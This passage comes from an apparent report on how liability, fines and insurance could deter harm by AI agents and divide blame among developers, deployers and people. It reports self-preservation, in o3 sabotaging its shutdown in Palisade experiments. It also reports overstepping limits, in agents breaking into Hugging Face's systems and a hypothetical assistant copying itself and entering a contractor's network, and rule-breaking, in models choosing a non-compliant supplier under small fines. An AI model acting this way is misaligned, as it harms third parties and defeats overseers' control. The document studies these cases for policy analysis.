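| Adaptive influence graphs | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Another method, CHIEF, found the right agent in 72.4% of failures of the hand-designed system. *ASCon* (2026) presents a specialised model that scored 81.6% for agents and 63.9% for steps, but on its own test set, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those on Who&When. *StepFinder* (2026) reports that simple models trained on sequences of steps generally outperformed language models at finding the faulty step, so small models may be enough for some of this work.

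Some of the published accuracy may come from patterns in the data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always blaming the first step was right in 15.9% of the 126 failures of automatically assembled teams. Only six of ten published results on Who&When clearly beat the best rule that ignored the log's contents. The best original method, which scored 25.4% on those 126 failures, was not one of the six. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a similar problem in Aegis, a benchmark where several agents can be at fault. Blaming every agent matched the language model GPT-4.1 on one common score but was 19 points worse at naming exactly the right set of agents.

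A newer version of the benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 runs in which researchers planted the error, according to *CatchBench* (2026). Planting the error makes the labels more reliable, but *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the runs still have several acceptable attributions.

### Missed attributions as smaller penalties

A missed attribution reduces the expected penalty just as an undetected harm does. If the penalty equals the loss, an agent's marginal penalty is the probability that the auditor blames it for a failure it caused. At the accuracy that adaptive influence graphs reached, that probability would be about 0.71 for the automatic teams and 0.64 for the hand-designed system. If the auditor picked one of five agents at random, the marginal penalty would be 0.2, the same as if the five split every loss equally.

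In training, a developer might penalise a particular step instead of the agent's whole run. If the developer relied on the hand-designed system, which identified the decisive step only 29.3% of the time, the penalty would usually fall on a different step, perhaps one where the agent did well.

The usual remedy, a larger penalty, also falls on agents that the auditor blames by mistake. If the auditor is 71.2% accurate and penalties are 1.4 times the loss, wrongly blamed agents would bear about 40 in penalties on average for every 100 of loss.

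Average accuracy can also hide large differences between agents. If the auditor always blames the first step, the agent that acts first has a marginal penalty of 1, because it avoids the whole penalty for every failure it prevents. Agents that act only later are never blamed, so their marginal penalty is zero, and multiplying the penalty doesn't change that.

### Do legal penalties deter AI agents?

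Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law will have to give AI agents their own incentives, because people can't check every decision an agent makes without losing much of the benefit of using one. They compare this to a murder committed by a shop employee. A legal system that could punish only the shop would overlook the person best able to prevent the crime.

One argument that the law can influence AI agents is that they pursue goals and adapt to obstacles. An agent might move its work to the cloud, for example, if its hardware is too slow. Like slow hardware, a fine makes some options less useful for reaching the goal. If the fine would set back the agent's goal by more than the harmful act would advance it, a competent agent will avoid the act, even if it doesn't fear punishment or care about the law. Almost every goal also requires money or computing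 power, so the law can influence agents with very different goals by taking these away.

Arbel and colleagues also built an interactive simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives. They invite sceptical readers to try it and see how the agents' choices shift as the expected payoffs change. But the article doesn't report any results from it, so their case still rests mainly on argument.

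*Law in Silico* (2025) offers some support from simulated societies. When its researchers described harsher legal consequences to the model Qwen2.5-72B, simulated rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell. However, the model was role-playing people. It may have learned from its training data that harsher punishment deters people, but not be deterred itself when it does a job.

### When a small fine is worse than none

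In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve language models, acting as agents for a company, to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation applied to the purchase. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. The instructions told the agent to keep costs down, and the researchers varied the wording of the regulation and the fine. They made each request 25 times.

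Breaking the rule saved $2,400. The small fine was also $2,400 and an audit was "unlikely", so an agent that only compared expected costs would break the rule. The large fine was $7,200 and an audit was "likely", so such an agent would comply. The table shows how often some of the models chose a certified supplier. "Command" means the instructions said certified suppliers were required, and "neutral" means they only mentioned the regulation.

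| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Neutral, no fine mentioned | Neutral, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

In the simple model of care, an agent that faces no penalty takes the least care. Here, though, mentioning a small fine often made compliance worse than mentioning no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price.

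Some models do respond to penalties. With the command wording, Gemini 3 Flash complied 34% of the time under the small fine and 100% under the large one, as deterrence theory predicts. Compliance also rose when the agent learned that another company had been fined, from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. But other models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, mostly followed the rule whatever the fine. A weak penalty therefore seems most harmful with a model that would have obeyed a plain command but starts comparing costs once a fine is mentioned.

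Other instructions could outweigh the fine. When the board had told the agent to put cost first, five of the models complied at most 4% of the time, however large the fine was. With the neutral wording and a small fine, a user's mention of a deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked fully restored compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. The models mentioned the regulation in 96% of the 6,743 classified violations, so they weren't simply overlooking it.

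This experiment is an imperfect test of the claim in *How to Count AIs*. The company would have paid the fine, so the experiment measured how the agents weighed their employer's costs, not how they responded to losing their own resources. Most of the models were available for companies to download and adapt, and stronger models may behave differently. With only 25 trials, each percentage in the table is uncertain by about 10 points either way, but the drop under deadlines is much too large and consistent to be due to chance.

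### Which copy should answer for the harm

Even an agent that weighs penalties carefully may ignore one that falls on somebody else. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins are happy as long as either one succeeds, Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The law would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first situation and as one in the second.

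AI agents can be much harder to tell apart. In another of the article's examples, a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, and the copies consult models from other companies. One of these systems connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist. Punishing a surviving copy would deter the others only if they cared what happened to it.

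Some evidence suggests that models distinguish losing one copy from losing all of them. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if shut down, resistance increased among the models that had already resisted. Small changes in wording also affected the results, so this doesn't settle what such a model counts as itself.

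The article proposes to avoid the question by creating a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by people and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every action on its behalf would need a digital key, and an agent with full access could give others narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. If an agent caused harm while using one of these keys, the A-corp would pay. It couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent had exceeded its authority, because the law wouldn't recognise that agent as a separate person.

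The loss falls on the shared property that all the copies depend on, and no individual copy is liable. The A-corp persists even after every agent that works for it has disappeared. The agents in charge therefore have a reason to give broad permissions only to agents that share their goals, and to watch the others. An A-corp that chooses badly will lose its money and be unable to buy computing power. Over time, the authors expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with consistent goals.

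This last step doesn't require AI agents to foresee penalties, which helps because language models respond unevenly to stated fines. But it requires repeated failures, and some harms are too serious to learn from in that way. A-corps would also generally have limited liability. Suppose one has assets of 100 and can gain 20 by taking a shortcut with a 10% chance of causing harm of 500. The expected harm is 50, but the A-corp can lose only its 100, so its expected penalty is 10, which is less than the 20 it would gain.

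An A-corp's human owner could make this worse by withdrawing its profits before a claim arrived, or by spreading risky work over many A-corps with few assets. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and capital requirements would make creating many A-corps expensive, and that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital. In those cases, the incentive to prevent harm would again depend on a person.

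## How blame is divided between AI agents, developers and deployers

If an AI agent owns nothing, blaming it for a loss doesn't make anyone pay, so the victim bears the loss unless a person or company is held liable for the agent. Economists studied "judgment-proof" injurers, who can't pay for all the harm they cause, long before AI agents existed, because people and small firms are often in that position.

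### Injurers who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with assets of $30,000 who would owe $100,000 for an accident. The injurer can lose only $30,000, so it chooses its care as if the harm were $30,000. In the earlier notation, an injurer with assets y that are less than the harm H minimises

x + p(x)·y

so k is y/H, or 0.3 here. In the numerical example with a harm of 100, an injurer with assets of 30 spends 3.40 on care instead of 4.61, and the expected harm is 3.33 instead of 1. With assets of 1 or less, it takes no care at all.

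Lack of assets also leads injurers to take on too much risky activity. An electric company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, because it can't lose more than it has.

The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, for the same reason as with reduced damages. In the numerical example, an injurer with assets of 40 would still meet the standard of 4.61 under negligence, but would spend only 3.69 under strict liability.

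This comparison assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the reverse when care costs money. Under strict liability, an injurer bankrupted by an accident would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so care effectively costs it less. Under negligence, a careful injurer keeps its remaining money after an accident, so it gets no such discount. The discount is small when accidents are rare.

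Neither article is about AI. If Shavell's model is applied to an AI agent without assets, k is zero for any fine on the agent itself. The agent may still respond to training or instructions, but someone with a reason to be careful has to provide them. One of Shavell's remedies for human injurers is to extend liability to parties who have assets and can control the injurer, as the law does when it makes employers pay for harm their employees cause.

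### Fining the firm or its agent

According to what economists call the Equivalence Principle, if a firm and its agent can make a contract, it doesn't matter which of them the regulator fines. An agent that expects a larger fine will ask for more pay, and the firm can reduce the penalties it imposes on the agent for accidents. Pommey (2020), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, shows that the principle fails if the agent may be unable to pay and the firm doesn't have to guarantee the agent's share of the fine.

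In the model, a principal hires an agent to prevent accidents but can't see how hard the agent works. After an accident, a regulator collects a total fine F and charges a fraction α of it to the agent. The principal and agent then respond to the fine they expect to pay between them:

what the agent can pay of αF + (1 − α)F

Suppose the fine is 100 and the principal can always pay its share. The table shows how much the two pay together.

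| Share of the fine charged to the agent | Agent has 20 | Agent has nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 100 | 80 |
| 50% | 70 | 50 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 |

Charging an agent that has 20 a share of up to 20% does not reduce the total. Each further unit charged to the agent reduces it by one. Pommey concludes that a regulator that wants as much care as possible should charge only the principal. Care still falls short of the best level, because the principal has to give the agent some of the profit to make it work hard.

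An AI agent doesn't need a share of the profit, so that part of the model doesn't apply to it. But the last column applies directly to an agent with no assets. If a court assigned the agent 50% of the fault for a loss and made no one pay that half, the company that ran the agent would have a k of 0.5.

Pommey finds that two partners who both work to prevent accidents, and may both be unable to pay, should bear almost equal penalties. Suppose they earn 100 between them and have no other money, and a regulator fines one of them 80 and the other 20. They can agree that the partner with the smaller fine keeps all the earnings if an accident happens, so that partner pays 20 and the other pays nothing. With fines of 50 each, they would still pay 50 under the same agreement. If one partner usually has more money, that partner should bear somewhat more of the penalty.

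A developer and a deployer resemble these partners if they share revenue and neither controls the other. Joint and several liability would work even better in this example, since whichever partner had the money would pay the full 100.

Companies do seem to use such arrangements. Pommey cites Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), which found that large firms left hazardous manufacturing to small firms with few assets. An AI company could similarly have a small subsidiary run its riskiest agents. However, a principal that is charged alone may be unable to pay the whole fine, or may abandon a useful business because the fine is too high.

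### Seven hundred agents and one company

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

A rule that divided the loss equally among those 700 agents would assign each of them 1/700 of it, or $10,000 of a hypothetical $7 million loss. Each agent's marginal penalty would also be 1/700, which is far too small to justify much care. If OpenAI is held responsible for all 700, it bears the whole $7 million and its marginal penalty is one.

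Whether a rule assigns any blame can depend on whom the auditor counts as a party. Suppose the attack would still have gone ahead if any single agent had been absent. Marginal contribution then assigns zero blame to each agent, so the total is zero. If the auditor instead treats the company as a single party, the same rule assigns it all the blame, because the company could have prevented the whole loss.

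The software case shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If one developer supplied both the coding agent and the reviewing agent, an auditor could assess the developer instead of the agents:

| Rule | Total blame, two agents counted | Total blame, one developer counted |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 80 | 100 |
| Average participation | 60 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 100 | 100 |

Counting companies also avoids having to decide which copy of an agent should bear the blame.

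OpenAI did answer for the Hugging Face attack, at least by explaining it in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it published in August 2026. According to Axios, it also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the company in September. The cost of the pause doesn't depend on how much harm Hugging Face suffered, so the pause doesn't give OpenAI a marginal penalty of one for that harm.

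Meta responded differently to a case of its own in August 2026, blaming a testing partner's misconfiguration. Even if such an explanation is correct, it doesn't show how much of the loss each company could have avoided. Suppose a partner's mistake causes a loss of 100, and the developer could have prevented 70 of it by checking the partner's settings. If the partner is liable for the whole loss, the developer has no financial reason to check next time. If the partner can pay only 10, the victim bears the other 90.

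### When nobody seems responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. We usually hold a manufacturer or operator responsible because it knows how a machine will behave and can control it. If the machine keeps learning after its release, its makers may be unable to predict or control its behaviour. Blaming them would then be unjust, but the machine can't be held responsible either. This gap comes from a lack of knowledge and control. The gap discussed earlier, in which no member of a group could have prevented the outcome alone, can arise even when everyone knows what the others will do.

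One reply is that a company can influence how often harm occurs without predicting each act. Suppose a developer expects its agent to cause five serious failures per million tasks, and better testing would reduce this to three. The developer can't say which tasks will fail, but it can lower the rate, and charging it for each failure gives it a reason to do the testing. Similarly, the law has long made owners of wild animals pay for the harm an animal does, even though nobody could have predicted exactly what it would do.

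This reply justifies making the developer pay, but it doesn't show that the developer is morally at fault, so someone who thinks only blameworthy people should bear a loss could still object. Matthias's argument is also stronger if nobody could have foreseen even the rate, because the developer then had no way to know which precautions were worth taking.

### The person closest to the machine

Sometimes the blame goes to a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In her account, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost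 control.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. US investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone instead of the road, and also criticised Uber's poor oversight of its drivers. The case supports Elish only in part, because the driver could probably have prevented the death, and people employed to monitor a machine need some incentive to do so.

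The repairable loss can separate what the person could have prevented from what the company could have prevented. Suppose an employee must approve 400 actions by AI agents every hour, or one every nine seconds. A harmful action gets through and causes a loss of 100. In nine seconds, the best possible reviewer would have prevented only 10 of this loss on average, while the company could have prevented 90 by slowing the agents down. Marginal contribution assigns 10 to the employee and 90 to the company.

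If the company puts all the blame on the employee, it over-blames the employee by 90. If the employee has only 20 in savings, the victim can recover no more than that, and the company loses nothing by keeping the pace at 400 an hour. The remedy is to charge the company for the harm it could have prevented while leaving the employee some reason to pay attention.

### When a contract moves the risk

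A developer can also use its contracts to pass the risk to deployers, by refusing to pay for any harm its system causes or by requiring the deployer to cover claims against the developer. Defenders of these contracts reply that companies can price this risk. Suppose a developer can spend 3 on a safeguard that reduces the expected harm by 10. If the deployer must pay for the harm, it will pay up to 10 more for the safer system, so the developer still gains by adding the safeguard.

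The reply fails if the deployer can't tell which system is safer, because it won't pay more for a safeguard it can't check. It also fails if the deployer is judgment-proof. If a deployer could pay only a tenth of the harm, the safeguard would save it only 1, so it wouldn't pay the 3 the safeguard costs. The contract would then weaken the developer's incentive without giving the deployer a strong enough incentive to replace it.

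Contracts work best between solvent companies that understand the risk. An outsider, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, never agreed to the terms and can't demand a lower price for accepting them. Courts and legislators therefore have to decide whether such terms bind only the two companies or also limit what the outsider can recover.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The legal news service DataGuidance notes that the directive's introduction counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

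An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. This partly answers Matthias, because a manufacturer can be liable for a system whose individual actions it couldn't foresee.

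An injured person often can't see how an AI system works. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts can take measures to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Courts also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a defect or its causal link to the damage is excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex, it can be enough to show that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

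These rules raise a developer's marginal penalty by making the developer more likely to pay for harm it caused. In the earlier example, a developer would pay for software tests only if k was above 0.6. If victims could prove 40% of valid claims without the new rules and 70% with them, the developer would start running the tests. These percentages are invented, since nobody yet knows how much the directive will change the share of valid claims that victims can prove.

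The presumptions could also make a careful developer pay for harm it didn't cause. But a careful developer is more likely to have test results that rebut them, which gives developers a reason to be careful. The duty to disclose evidence weakens the incentive to hide records, but it covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so it does less to encourage companies to create logs.

Companies that are liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the injured person by pointing to a deployer's mistake, and no contract can exclude or limit that liability. The manufacturer may still recover money from other liable companies afterwards. In one case, the directive allows companies to waive this right by contract. The maker of a finished product can agree not to claim against a small company that supplied a defective software component.

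The directive doesn't usually make a deployer liable merely for using a system badly. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the system outside the original manufacturer's control. Otherwise, the deployer's marginal penalty depends mainly on national law. If the manufacturer is outside the European Union, victims can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, who is easier to sue.

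These rules don't cover every loss. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional property and data. The company in the software case therefore couldn't use the directive to recover its $100,000. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. Where the defence succeeds, it reduces the manufacturer's marginal penalty to zero.

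The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people who sued a developer or deployer for carelessness by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, under some conditions, that the carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal didn't change existing penalties, but deployers avoided an increase that the Product Liability Directive mostly doesn't replace.

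### California's two statutes

Under a Californian statute, AB 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The prohibition has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts describes it as narrow but targeted.

AB 316 raises the marginal penalty for a developer or deployer that would otherwise have escaped liability by making this argument. It doesn't create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly at fault.

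The last argument can still leave part of the loss uncompensated. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, but each owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering (several liability). If a deployer can't pay its share of the latter, the victim doesn't recover it.

A second statute, SB 813, began as a bill to protect developers. Its March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harm from an AI system certified by an approved private organisation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield", because developers of certified systems could have used it as a defence against certain claims. For those claims, certification would have reduced the developer's marginal penalty to zero.

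The version that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 has no such shield. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a system for approving independent auditors, but no company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The statute doesn't make anyone liable solely for failing to meet such a standard.

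SB 813 therefore leaves the formal marginal penalty unchanged. In practice, it might reduce the penalty for companies that pass an audit, if juries find the audit persuasive. The company being audited may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. An auditor may still hope for repeat business, so SB 813 also requires the agency to consider how auditors manage conflicts of interest.

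### Proposals in the US Congress

Bills introduced in the 119th US Congress would move developer liability in opposite directions. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. This would raise developers' marginal penalty, especially in states whose courts don't treat software as a product. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability.

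Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from some lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use its system to serve clients. The developer would first have to publish specified information about the system, and it would get no protection for reckless or deliberate misconduct. For the errors it covers, the bill would reduce the developer's marginal penalty to zero and leave the professional responsible.

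A doctor who knows a system's limits may be well placed to catch its mistakes, and publishing those limits would help. But a doctor can't retrain the system or test it on thousands of cases. The bill would work well only if professionals could recognise safer systems and would pay more for them. Otherwise, professionals could end up taking the blame for the system's mistakes.

Congress could also block liability indirectly by overriding state laws. A measure in a 2025 budget bill would have discouraged states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. A broad federal ban on state AI laws might stop courts from applying AB 316. Any company that could then use the defence AB 316 forbids would face a lower marginal penalty. The ban's effect on ordinary negligence claims would depend on its wording.

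### Safe harbours and caps

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. Supporters argue that companies need to know in advance what the law requires, and that small developers can't afford years of litigation over an unsettled question. Protection also gives a company a reason to meet the standard. Whether this improves safety depends on how strong liability was before the safe harbour.

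Suppose a system's expected harm is 20. One set of tests costs 3 and reduces that harm by 10, and a monitoring tool costs 2 and reduces it by another 5. A law protects any developer that runs the tests, but the law doesn't mention the tool.

| Chance of paying for harm without protection | Developer's choice without protection | Developer's choice with protection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Tests and monitoring | Tests only |
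| 20% | Neither | Tests only |

At 100%, both precautions save the developer more than they cost, so the developer would buy both without a safe harbour. The safe harbour makes the system less safe because it lets the developer skip the monitoring tool. At 20%, the tests would save the developer only 2 and the tool only 1, so the developer buys neither and expects to pay 4 in damages. With the safe harbour, it can avoid those damages by spending 3 on the tests. A weak liability rule can therefore make a safe harbour attractive, but strengthening the rule would improve safety more, because the developer would also have a reason to add monitoring.

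Critics add that a standard for AI can quickly become outdated. Under a negligence rule, a court can ask after an accident whether the company should have done more, but a safe harbour may omit precautions that nobody knew about when officials wrote the standard. Protection that expires quickly, or that excludes known faults, would reduce this problem. Like a negligence rule, a safe harbour also does not limit how much risky work a company takes on.

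Supporters of liability caps argue that companies can't insure against unlimited losses and that investors may avoid a useful industry if one accident could ruin them. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for nuclear accidents. Reactor operators must carry insurance, and all of them contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds that coverage. This gives operators some reason to monitor one another, although each pays only part of the cost of another's accident.

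A company's assets already cap what it can pay. If an AI company with assets of $50 billion might cause a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm, its k is at most 0.05. A legal cap of $60 billion wouldn't change this, because the company couldn't pay that much, but a cap of $10 billion would lower k to 0.01. The argument that a company needs a cap to make its worst loss finite is therefore weak, though a cap may still help it stay in business after an accident. Weil proposes to raise k by charging developers punitive damages for smaller accidents, before a catastrophe makes full payment impossible.

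### What insurance can restore

Insurance can make a judgment-proof company face the full expected harm, because the company pays a premium before anything goes wrong. But a company with few assets has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought full coverage for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses the injurer would never have had to bear. The law may therefore have to make insurance compulsory.

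*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) describes a person with assets of $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected liability is $1,000. Coverage of $500,000 costs $5,000 at a fair price, so the person has more reason to consider whether the activity is worthwhile. If the insurer can see how careful the person is, reducing the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the premium by $500, whereas without insurance it would save only $100 in expected liability.

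If the insurer can't observe care, compulsory insurance can make things worse. In the earlier numerical example, an injurer with full coverage spends 4.61 on care if its premium depends on its care, but nothing otherwise. Even partial coverage weakens the incentive, because the insurer pays part of the damages and the premium leaves the injurer with less to lose.

Lawmakers could instead require companies to have a minimum amount of assets. This doesn't make qualifying companies less careful, so it may work better than insurance when insurers can't observe how careful a company is. But it shuts out some companies whose work would do more good than harm. Shavell's 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. A firm without millions in assets might still gladly pay $100,000 to operate the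 plant.

Insurance is still far from rewarding companies for using AI agents carefully. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of the risk falls under existing policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, which they call "silent coverage". A company with such a policy pays the same premium however carefully it uses its agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, so companies with assets again stand to lose money if their agents cause harm, but the victims of companies that cannot pay are left without compensation.

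Surveys suggest that insurers may also misjudge their customers. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and questions, so comparing them gives only rough evidence of misjudgment.

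Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test AI systems directly and base premiums on the results. They argue that records of past claims will go out of date too quickly, since the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. They think policies that explicitly cover AI agents could have limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Many contributors to their report work in insurance, and its lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so they have a commercial interest in this market.

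Even accurate premiums can't protect an insurer against losses that happen together. Three companies provide the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could harm the customers of many businesses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 deployers for 10 each and holds reserves of 100. It can pay if ten of them have accidents, but if a shared fault causes accidents at all 100, it owes 1,000, can pay only a tenth, and is therefore judgment-proof too.

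For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest a fund owned jointly by the developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs, and government support. The fund would spread one developer's losses among its rivals, so its members would need to charge riskier developers more. If the government pays without charging for the risk, victims may receive compensation, but taxpayers bear the cost and the developer's marginal penalty stays low.
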